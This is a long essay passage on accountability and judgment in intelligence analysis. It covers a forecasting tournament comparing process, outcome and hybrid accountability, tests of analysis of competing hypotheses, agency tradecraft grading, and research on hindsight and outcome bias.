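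A short session also gives people little time to learn how to satisfy an evaluator without thinking harder, as an analyst might after several annual reviews. It could miss a benefit of process accountability too. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that process accountability leads people to search for information in a less biased way, but that this takes time to affect their commitment to a failing course of action.

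Sluga accepts that accountability in the laboratory differs from accountability at work, but thinks this can be useful because researchers can cheaply test arrangements that no organization has tried and see which are worth copying. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but any agency that copied an arrangement would still have to test it on its own staff.

Evidence from people at work is scarce. In a survey by Doney and Armstrong (1996), professional buyers who said they had to answer for process also reported putting more effort into gathering and analysing information, while those who said they had to answer for results did not. The survey relied on buyers' own accounts of their effort and did not measure whether their decisions were better. Of the nine experiments that Sharon and colleagues pooled, only a ten-month forecasting study recruited professionals, through channels such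 as research centres and science blogs.

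## A ten-month forecasting experiment with process, outcome and hybrid accountability

In 2011 Tetlock and Mellers called for intelligence agencies to measure the accuracy of their estimates. They later helped run an experiment that measured the accuracy of 1,850 forecasters from August 2014 to June 2015, using questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning, their results or both.

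The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015. They could write down their reasons and change a forecast at any time until the question closed. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the experiment as part of a forecasting tournament. Ninety-four percent of the forecasters had a university degree, and 39 percent had taken part the year before.

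### How the researchers judged each group

Everyone first took a 90-minute online course. It taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, to look for information, to update their forecasts and to review their mistakes. It also covered the leaders and institutions that shape political events. The researchers then assigned people at random to three groups:

| Group | What the researchers told them | Feedback during the season |
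|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Their goal was accuracy, whatever process they used | Accuracy scores about three times a month, as questions closed, and a ranking |
| Process | Only the quality of their forecasting process counted, and bad luck on a question could not lower their score | A monthly process score and examples of well-written reasoning |
| Hybrid | Accuracy and process counted equally | Both |

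All three groups learned how the questions turned out. Forecasters in the process group could therefore see when they had been wrong, but they received their accuracy scores only after the season ended.

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from behaviour. The researchers searched three years of tournament data for habits that accurate forecasters shared, and chose four:

- how many forecasts a person made per question
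- how many links she put in her written reasons
- how often she clicked on news stories
- how many of her comments she marked as especially useful.

Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers calculated this half but not which habits counted, so they could not easily inflate it.

The other half came from fellow forecasters who were not competing with them. These raters scored the marked comments from one to five, based on how much a comment helped their own forecasts and how well its writer applied the training. They did not see the writer's name or probability. An average of about 11 people rated each comment, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters.

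This form of process accountability let people decide which guidelines suited a question. It also had more evidence behind it than most organizations' procedures do, since the researchers had tested the training in earlier years and checked how the scored habits related to accuracy.

### Scoring a forecast

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75 percent chance that North Korea will test a long-range missile by a certain date, and so 25 percent that it will not. If it does, the truth is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and her score is:

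(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely certain forecast that turns out wrong. A forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. A forecaster who gives a 75 percent chance that North Korea will test a missile scores 1.125 if it does not. The researchers scored each day's forecast and averaged the scores over the days, so forecasters gained by reaching the right answer early.

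A forecaster also gets her best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 75 percent and says so, she can expect an average score of 0.375. If she claims to be certain, she can expect to score 0 three times in four and 2 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Understating her confidence also worsens her expected score, since a forecast of 60 percent would average 0.42.

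### Accuracy of the groups and of the people in them

For the main comparison, the researchers averaged each group's forecasts every day and scored the average as if it came from one person. The last column of the table gives an equivalent forecast for each result on questions with two possible answers.

| Group | Brier score of the averaged forecasts | Equivalent to always giving the right answer |
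|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |

The process group did significantly worse than both of the others. In the statistical model in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, its score on the earliest questions was 0.021 worse than the outcome group's when a question opened and 0.063 worse when it closed. All groups became more accurate as the closing date approached, but the outcome group improved faster. The process group also fell further behind on questions later in the season, but this change was small and only marginally significant. The model appears to treat each day's average as a separate observation, although these averages probably change little from one day to the next, so its estimates may be less certain than they look.

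The gaps grew more over the season when the researchers measured accuracy by absolute distance, which adds up the errors without squaring them. This measure deserves less weight because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event is 75 percent likely can expect a score of 0.75 if she says so and 0.5 if she claims certainty, and lower scores are better. The outcome group's growing lead could therefore partly reflect bolder forecasts.

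The average person in the process group scored only 0.018 worse than the average person in the outcome group, about a third of the gap between the groups' averaged forecasts. Individuals in the two groups did not detectably differ on early questions, but those in the outcome group did better on later ones. Individuals in the hybrid group were as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

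One possible reason for the larger gap between the averages is that process forecasters thought more alike. Averaging helps more when forecasts differ. For example, if two people forecast 90 and 50 percent for an event that happens, they score 0.02 and 0.50, a mean of 0.26, but their average forecast of 70 percent scores 0.18. People who try to follow the same guidelines and read the same model comments may differ less. The gap could also come from differences in who answered which questions. If the first explanation is right, process accountability would reduce accuracy more when an agency pools many analysts' judgments than when it relies on one analyst.

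In all three groups, people who reported using more of the training's guidelines made better forecasts. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, did worst. Careful people may both follow guidelines and forecast well, in which case rewarding others for following the guidelines will not make them as accurate. The training made little difference that year, although earlier experiments in the tournament had found that it helped. Outcome forecasters who had not taken the course scored 0.27, about the same as those who had.

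### More persuasive, but no more accurate

The experiment also tested how forecasters' written explanations affected their readers. In one case, a forecaster gave a 15 percent chance that any government would announce a no-fly zone over Syria by a certain date. He explained that a no-fly zone would require either the Syrian regime's cooperation or the destruction of its air defences. Another forecaster read this without seeing his probability, rated it "very useful" and lowered her own forecast from 30 to 15 percent. No government announced a no-fly zone, so the change improved her score for the days that followed from 0.18 to 0.045.

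When readers read a comment from the process group, they changed their forecasts 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for the hybrid group and 8.2 percent for the outcome group. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people who must defend their thinking have a reason to spell it out. In all three groups, about 85 percent of the changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement per change was about the same.

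Out of every 1,000 readings, process accountability led to about 106 changed forecasts, of which 90 were improvements. Outcome accountability led to 82 changes, of which 70 were improvements. Readers gained more in total from the process group's comments because they acted on them more often, although each change was no more valuable. Some of the gain in every group may have come from returning to an old forecast.

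An agency that keeps records benefits from clear accounts of its analysts' reasoning, because they can help colleagues who never speak to the analyst. But the group that wrote the most persuasive explanations also made the least accurate forecasts, so a reviewer who is impressed by a file cannot infer that its author was more likely to be right. Raters also found the process group's comments more useful, largely because its members wrote longer comments and applied more of the training concepts. Better forecasters tended to receive higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.27.

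### Weak points in the comparison

The researchers tested only one version of each kind of accountability, and they acknowledge that critics could blame the process group's results on vague guidelines or slow feedback. The outcome group received feedback on its accuracy three times a month. The process group received a score once a month, which did not include other forecasters' ratings for the first three months. The groups therefore differed in how quickly they received feedback as well as in what they were accountable for.

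The process group may also have received a confusing message. In the published copy of the group's monthly letter, the researchers first tell forecasters that they will judge them on accuracy, and then describe the process scores. This is probably a slip, but if the letters went out that way, some forecasters may have been unsure how they would be judged. The process group also kept fewer of its forecasters, about 80 percent compared with 85 percent in the outcome group, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

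A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, much worse than any other group. The researchers recruited its members through press coverage of earlier tournaments, with fewer entry requirements, and ran it on a separate platform. They report that they randomly assigned people on this platform to either no accountability or a separate outcome-accountability group, which scored 0.28. But when they compare these two groups, they say that they did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random. Both statements could be true if the second means only that they did not draw this group from the 1,850 people in the main experiment, but the wording leaves some doubt.

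Even if the division was random, the outcome group on this platform had about 15 minutes of training, while the no-accountability group had no feedback and, according to the main text, no training, although a table caption implies that it was trained. Lack of feedback alone might explain much of the difference. The researchers' estimate that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability depends on the no-accountability group, so it is weak evidence. The experiment includes no randomized comparison between process accountability and no accountability.

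As in the laboratory experiments, the participants risked little by being wrong, so the tournament does not show whether people choose procedures to protect themselves from blame.

### When to combine the two

Hybrid accountability looks best when an organization needs both individually accurate forecasters and explanations that colleagues can use, and learns results often enough to score the forecasts. In the tournament, the hybrid group matched the outcome group's individual accuracy and had most of the process group's persuasiveness. An organization that wanted only the most accurate combined forecast would have done slightly better by judging people on results alone.

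The researchers had worried that conflicting demands might lead people to pursue one goal and ignore the other, or to delay decisions. They found little sign of this, but they tested only equal weights for process and outcome. They suggest that the weights should depend on the people, the task and how reliably good procedure leads to good results.

Other evidence for combining process and outcome accountability is mixed. *What I do or how I do it* (2021) examined whether accountability leads people to try new approaches. In its experiment, 227 students ran a virtual lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They chose its location, colour, price and recipe, saw their profit after each round, and had a letter from the previous manager explaining what had worked for him. Students who expected to explain both their strategy and their profits tried more new combinations than those who expected to explain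 only their profits. But the test of whether the two demands reinforced each other narrowly missed statistical significance, and a second analysis, of how long students kept experimenting, found no such effect. The researchers also excluded 16 students who had misunderstood what they would have to explain, which weakens the random assignment. Only one of their two surveys of employees found that the demands reinforced each other.

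The lemonade experiment also complicates the explanation for the tournament's results. Chang and colleagues had expected the outcome group to pull ahead because it was freer to experiment. But lemonade sellers who answered for profits were about one and a half times as likely to stop experimenting at any given point as those who answered for strategy. One possible reason is that the students, unlike the process forecasters, did not know which methods their evaluators preferred. Neither study settles this, because the tournament did not measure experimentation directly, and trying more recipes is not the same as making better judgments.

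### Where results are rare or slow

Forecasters in the tournament had more than 130 questions with clear answers in ten months. An analyst who estimates whether a government will build a nuclear weapon within ten years may wait most of her career for a clear answer. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results would hold with fewer chances to learn from feedback. They consider the findings most relevant to forecasts that look about 12 to 24 months ahead.

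The tournament detected the gap between the process and outcome groups with 135 questions. By a rough calculation, an equally large and consistent gap elsewhere would take about 40 questions to distinguish from chance. An agency that learned the answers to ten questions a year would need about four years, even if it averaged the forecasts of hundreds of people in each group, as the tournament did. A manager judging one analyst would have a much noisier record.

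In such cases, an agency could ask analysts for dated forecasts of earlier steps, such as whether inspectors will find undeclared equipment within a year. This would restore some feedback, although an analyst who predicts these steps well may still be wrong about the final result. If even this is impossible, the agency can only judge the process, but the tournament gives little assurance that doing so would improve accuracy. The tournament's process standard was based on three years of scored forecasts, and an agency that never learns how its estimates turned out cannot develop a standard that way.

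## Whether structured techniques improve intelligence judgments, and why analysts use them

The tournament did not test any structured technique, because its forecasters could reason as they liked. Most experiments on such techniques study analysis of competing hypotheses, the matrix method from the reactor case. They usually compare people who use it with people who follow no set method.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

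One such experiment took place inside a British intelligence organization. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 analysts on a training course, who had an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups. One group had half a day of training in the method and had to use it. The control group could work as it liked and learned the method afterwards.

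The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and what share of its members had each of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language. They knew which features the man had, and the story included a truth serum, so they did not have to doubt his answers. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that he belonged to each one.

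| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability | Probability if all tribes were the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | about 35% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | about 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | about 34% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | about 15% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. The man's features fit Acanda and Conda about equally well, and Conda is much more likely only because it has six times as many members. Analysis of competing hypotheses has no step to account for such base rates.

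| What the analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 features | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each feature separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how much the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method improved the written work in ways that a tradecraft evaluator would notice, but the answers were no better. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a large effect. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in correct answers runs from 24 percentage points worse with the method to 29 points better.

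The method also did not make analysts more consistent. Nine of the 25 who used it reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. In the control group, the researchers could check consistency only for the 16 analysts who had chosen to use some kind of scoring rule. All 16 reached a conclusion that matched their scoring, but they may have been the more orderly analysts.

Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the method's central rule, which is to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Most counted supporting evidence too. Advocates could therefore say that the experiment tested a poor version of the method, but agencies also depart from this rule. A UK Defence Intelligence handbook tells analysts to score how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and then add up the scores, so they total the support for each hypothesis instead of eliminating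 hypotheses.

Critics could also object that real intelligence problems are less tidy. Dhami and colleagues reply that the method should have done better on a simple task than on a murky one. This does not fully answer the objection, because the task could not show two of the method's main benefits in the reactor case, which were helping analysts think of an overlooked explanation and notice a deception. The researchers gave the analysts all four hypotheses, and nobody in the story was lying.

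### Correcting the numbers afterwards

After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire asking how likely it was that the man belonged to each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but on average they added up to 177 percent among analysts who had used the method and 154 percent among those who had not. The trained group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by an average of 33 points.

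The analysts who used the method were much better at judging which features were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. But this did not help them reach better conclusions. People in the control group who rated the features well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while the trained group showed almost no such link. One possible reason is that counting inconsistencies discards much of what the analyst has learned about the strength of the evidence.

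Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100 percent improved accuracy more than the training did. For example, if an analyst gives the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which adds up to 120, the closest set that adds up to 100 is 15, 25, 35 and 25. This adjustment reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted numbers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9, and averaging just three analysts' numbers achieved most of the possible gain.

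Part of this improvement is mechanical, because averages tend towards the middle, and averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. However, averaging the analysts' answers also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random answers did not. The researchers tried this on only one problem, so the size of the gain may differ on others. Unlike a matrix, the correction gives an analyst no record of careful reasoning to show a reviewer.

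### Other tests of the method

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used more realistic evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence came in phrases such as "highly likely" and in the letter and number codes that agencies use to rate informants. Each participant first said what probability these terms meant to them, so the researchers could check whether their later judgments followed from those probabilities.

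The method gave no advantage on any of several tests of coherence, or how well people's judgments fit together. Its users also tended to treat evidence that supported both explanations equally as if it favoured one of them. The experiment could not test accuracy because there were no correct answers.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people judged probabilities before and after using the method. Their judgments became less coherent, and their averaged judgments less accurate. Users also tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. An analyst in the reactor case might make the same mistake if two officials repeated the same rumour about a failed pump.

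Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught to British intelligence agencies. According to Karvetski and Mandel, she found that it did not reduce confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the effects of the order in which evidence arrives. Based on a meta-analysis in her book's chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, accountability probably influences these order effects, so an experiment without accountability may not show how strong they are in an agency.

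Earlier results were mixed. An experiment by the research organization MITRE (2004), with only 24 participants, found that people's existing beliefs affected how they assessed new evidence. The method reduced this bias only among participants without intelligence experience, partly because the experienced ones were already less biased. Artner and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another.

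Most of the later evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, worked on the tribe experiment, the graffiti experiment and the before-and-after comparison of judgments. Whitesmith's result is therefore valuable as a separate check.

*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy, measured by Brier scores, by 6 to 11 percent over a control group in tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored. Unlike analysis of competing hypotheses, the training covered base rates.

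### What the agencies published

The experiments provide little evidence of how often analysts use the techniques at work. The RAND researchers looked at three small sets of finished reports and counted those that showed signs of a structured technique.

| Reports | Number reviewed | Number using a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council reports, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
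| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA reports on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

In two of the National Intelligence Council's four reports, the technique appeared only in a box or appendix. Analysts may also have used techniques without saying so, but the researchers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers because nearly all of them had a note describing their research methods.

None of the 63 reports explicitly used analysis of competing hypotheses, the technique that researchers have tested most. Alternative scenarios were the most common technique, and evidence against the competing-hypotheses matrix does not settle whether scenarios work. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will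 happen.

Scenarios can also protect analysts from blame, since a paper that describes four futures is less likely to leave out the one that happens. The CIA papers limited this protection by stating which outcome was most likely. But the RAND researchers found that the signs meant to show which scenario was coming true were sometimes too general to detect or measure. A paper with such vague signs is hard to prove wrong, like the invented estimate about North Korea that Tetlock and Mellers criticized.

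The researchers thought that reports using the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgments more clearly, while reports without them mostly assumed that current trends would continue. However, the reviewers knew which reports used a technique, and a paper built around alternative scenarios will do well when it is graded on whether it considers alternatives. The researchers did not examine whether the reports' judgments were accurate.

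The finding that agencies had made little effort to evaluate the techniques came partly from the RAND team's 2014 interviews with managers and specialists in analytic methods. Heuer said in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically. Artner said in 2022 that the agencies had not funded a continuation of the RAND study. But the agencies did pay for some research on accuracy, including the forecasting tournaments.

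### Who uses the techniques, and why

Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency for his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, then interviewed 15 of them. About one in three said they never used structured techniques. Use was linked to analytic training (Cramér's V = 0.41, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one) and more weakly to how valuable analysts thought the techniques were (0.23). The survey found no significant link between use and time pressure.

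The last result is surprising, because almost everyone in the RAND interviews mentioned that many analysts find the techniques too time-consuming. Deadlines may affect when analysts use the techniques more than which analysts use them, so that the same person uses a technique in a long assessment and skips it in a daily briefing. A survey of 80 people could also easily miss a modest link.

These results count against a simple version of the blame-avoidance theory, in which every analyst uses the matrix to protect themselves from blame. If it offered strong protection for little effort, few analysts would do without it. Dhami and colleagues also cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using analysis of competing hypotheses even after training and repeated instructions.

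But the survey does not rule out blame avoidance as a motive. An analyst may value a technique because it makes her more accurate or because it helps her get a draft past her manager, and training may teach her either to reason better or to recognize what reviewers want. The link with training could also arise because analysts who already like the techniques sign up for more courses.

Individual analysts may also have had little blame to fear. Riehle, a former US intelligence officer, notes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025) that the public usually doesn't learn who wrote an assessment. The Defense Intelligence Agency reports its tradecraft scores in aggregate, not to each analyst. Coulthart's survey predates the 2022 law on tradecraft standards and performance evaluations, so repeating it could show whether analysts use structured techniques more now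 that the stakes are higher, as the blame model predicts.

Agencies had more to fear after two public failures, and they promoted the techniques, but many analysts did not use them. This suggests that agencies needed a visible procedure more than analysts did. The same pattern would also arise if managers sincerely believed in the techniques and analysts did not.

The interviews offer little direct evidence of either motive. The reasons that Artner and colleagues report for using the techniques include rigour, collaboration and openness to readers, but not protection from blame. Few analysts would tell an interviewer that they use a method to cover themselves, so its absence is weak evidence against that motive. The clearest admission of self-protection that Riehle describes concerns wording and dates from 1951, when Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed its own forecasts and conceded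 that it had sometimes written "somewhat equivocally and so allowed ourselves a fairly wide margin of error".

### Do high grades go with correct judgments?

If reports that score well on tradecraft standards are also more accurate, a good record of how an analyst worked would be evidence of good judgment as well as a defence against blame. The US system does not check whether high-scoring reports are more accurate. Riehle describes how two evaluators from the Director of National Intelligence's office separately grade each sampled report from 0 to 3 on every standard except accuracy, which they leave out because it is too hard to judge. The two then agree on a score and pass it to a third evaluator for review.

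The Defense Intelligence Agency has run a similar system since about 2008. In 2010 its head of analysis said its reports were steadily getting closer to the standards. The analysis may have improved, or analysts may have learned what evaluators look for. The agency gives analysts a matrix of desirable characteristics to use when drafting, and evaluators grade the reports with the same matrix.

The grades may be unreliable. Riehle cites research that found evaluations against the standards can vary widely, and other researchers who concluded that the ratings do not validly measure rigour. If two evaluators would grade the same report differently, the grades cannot track accuracy closely, even if good tradecraft leads to better judgments. The Director's office and the Defense Department's counterintelligence analysts have trained evaluators to try to reduce this problem.

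Agencies can sometimes score accuracy, as the Director's office did on request in a 2016 review of the Office of Naval Intelligence. It judged 87 percent of the wider intelligence community's forecasts accurate, compared with about 56 percent of the naval office's. But it classed 45 percent of all judgments as unclear and assessed accuracy separately from the other standards. In Canada, outside experts found that about 80 percent of one unit's forecasts were clear enough to score, and that the unit rarely got these wrong.

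Riehle also gives an example of a report that would have done well on both counts. In October 1990, US analysts predicted that Yugoslavia would break up and that ethnic violence would follow. The estimate was well written and accurate, although it had little effect on policy. But one famous success cannot show whether well-graded reports are right more often than others.

A proper study could take several hundred graded reports, have outside experts score the accuracy of their forecasts without seeing the grades, and compare the scores with the grades. It would have to adjust for difficulty, since a well-argued report on an unpredictable leader may be wrong more often than a careless one on population growth. It would also have to count vague forecasts, or an agency could improve its record by making fewer forecasts that can be checked.

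The tribe experiment gives weak evidence that consistency, at least, may be worth grading. Of the five analysts who scored the evidence consistently, four chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who scored it inconsistently. Dhami and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but they used a test designed for paired observations. An ordinary exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is suggestive at best with only five consistent analysts.

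### Whether transparency helps without better accuracy

The transparency that Gustafson values could help even if it doesn't make analysts more accurate, because a reviewer or colleague might catch their errors. The tribe experiment offers some support for this. Because every trained analyst drew a matrix, the researchers could check all 25 conclusions against the work behind them, and they found nine that did not match. They could check only 16 people in the control group. An attentive supervisor could have sent those nine conclusions back, although correcting the mismatch would not necessarily have led to the right tribe.

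The published reports in the RAND review were harder to inspect. Most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample did not explain how the scenarios were developed, or whether they came from a structured method or expert intuition, so readers could not see why those scenarios had been chosen.

Heuer thought the matrix would also help teams by showing where colleagues disagree and making the disagreement less personal. In *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008), nine groups of three students used a shared version of the method. Bias was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs than in groups with mixed beliefs. Because every group used the matrix, the study could not isolate its effect, but like-minded groups were still biased when they used it.

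The systematic review in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But it also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which weakens the case for the central rule of the competing-hypotheses matrix. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in their existing views.

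The same review found that conflict tends to improve analysis and that working face to face reduces creativity. Coulthart's own experiment with 21 graduate students supported the second finding. Teams might therefore gain more if analysts filled in their matrices separately and then argued about the cells where they differed. To test whether the matrix helps, researchers could give some teams matrices and others ordinary written notes, plant the same errors in both, and count how many each team catches.

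## How people judge a decision after it has failed

The blame model assumes that superiors blame an analyst less for an error if she can show them a file. Whether they do depends on how people judge decisions once they know the result. Psychologists have studied two biases that work against the analyst. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Outcome bias leads them to rate decisions made on the same information differently depending on the results. In the reactor case, a supervisor with hindsight bias thinks the analyst should have foreseen the plutonium. A supervisor with outcome bias may accept that it looked unlikely and still think she reasoned badly because she was wrong.

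### Knowing how it ended

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words, such as an account of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Four other groups did the same, but their passage ended with a sentence that presented one outcome as what had happened. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four endings were false.

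| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students who did not know the ending | Average probability from students told that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurka victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events. Telling people an outcome raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also affected which facts they thought had mattered. On a seven-point scale, students told that the British had won gave an average importance of 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution from their defeats, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

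A supervisor who knows about the plutonium is likely to read the matrix in the same way. The shielded casks will look like the decisive clue, and the order for pump seals will look like an obvious trick, although in August each was one of five rows.

Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it, which was not significantly less than the original gap. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed how likely other students who had not been told it had rated it, and overestimated by 8.7 points. A supervisor who sincerely tries to put himself in the analyst's position may therefore still judge her by what he has learned since.

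People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events that had not. A dated written forecast corrects errors in either direction, and it stops an analyst and her colleagues from claiming that they suspected plutonium all along.

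Later tests give different estimates of the size of hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect. The correlation was 0.17, equivalent to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between people who know the outcome and people who do not. Questions about almanac facts can produce unusually large effects, so experiments that use them may exaggerate how much hindsight matters elsewhere.

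FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat well-known studies, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's paper. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. Their estimate from all the comparisons combined was 0.12, with a published 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. The estimate should be near the middle of that interval, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. The other failure, a 2024 study by Pinto, may report the same data, because both studies looked at depressive symptoms and describe their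 results in almost the same words.

### The same decision, rated by its result

Fischhoff asked people about probabilities, whereas Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the probabilities and then asked about the quality of decisions. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

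In a study by Baron and Hershey, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, they gave the physician an average of 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Seven of the eight students who were asked said they should not take the outcome into account, yet these seven had done so.

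The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey also tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can choose between $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if they read that he won and −6.5 if they read that he lost. The result of an option he had turned down also affected the ratings. When he took the $200, people rated his decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

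Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey note that a reviewer who doesn't know what the decision maker knew may reasonably take a disaster as a sign of a bad decision, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. This is a good reason to keep a file. If the supervisor can see what the analyst knew and how she weighed it, he learns nothing more about the quality of her reasoning from the plutonium. But he has to trust the file, and he has little reason to trust an undated matrix. Even people in the experiments, who knew everything the decision maker knew, let the outcome affect their judgment, so a complete file should reduce the blame for an error but not remove it.

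The effect looks larger when each person sees only one outcome, as a real reviewer does. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart operation to 692 people online:

| Who decided to operate | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
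| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

People judged a failed operation more harshly when the physician had chosen it for someone else. Intelligence analysts are in a position closer to the physician's, because other people's safety depends on their judgments. Aiyer and colleagues used a single case, and every group in their study learned the outcome, so the results do not show how much of the gap between judgments of successful and failed operations comes from praise for success and how much from blame for failure.

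Only 44 participants said they should not consider the outcome, and they showed the bias too. The average participant thought the outcome should count, so telling such people that outcome bias is a mistake may not change their ratings.

When the operation failed, participants were also less inclined to think that most people would have chosen it (3.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.04 when it succeeded). A written standard is therefore of some use to an analyst after a failure. Her superiors may doubt that a colleague would have reached the same conclusion, but she can at least use the standard to show that a colleague would have taken the same steps.

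Outcomes also affect professional reviewers' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or a permanent one temporary. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury became permanent and rose by 28 points when it became temporary. The difference was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

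The anesthesiologists used their own sense of reasonable practice, so the experiment does not show whether written criteria would have made them more consistent. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends that an independent panel use a structured method to assess the care itself, without learning the outcome. An intelligence agency can do this more easily than a hospital, because its evaluators can grade a report before anybody knows whether it is right.

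### A flood judged before and after

A negligence trial is the hardest case, because the jury meets only after the harm. US courts often describe reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm times its severity. Jurors must use the probability as it appeared before the harm occurred.

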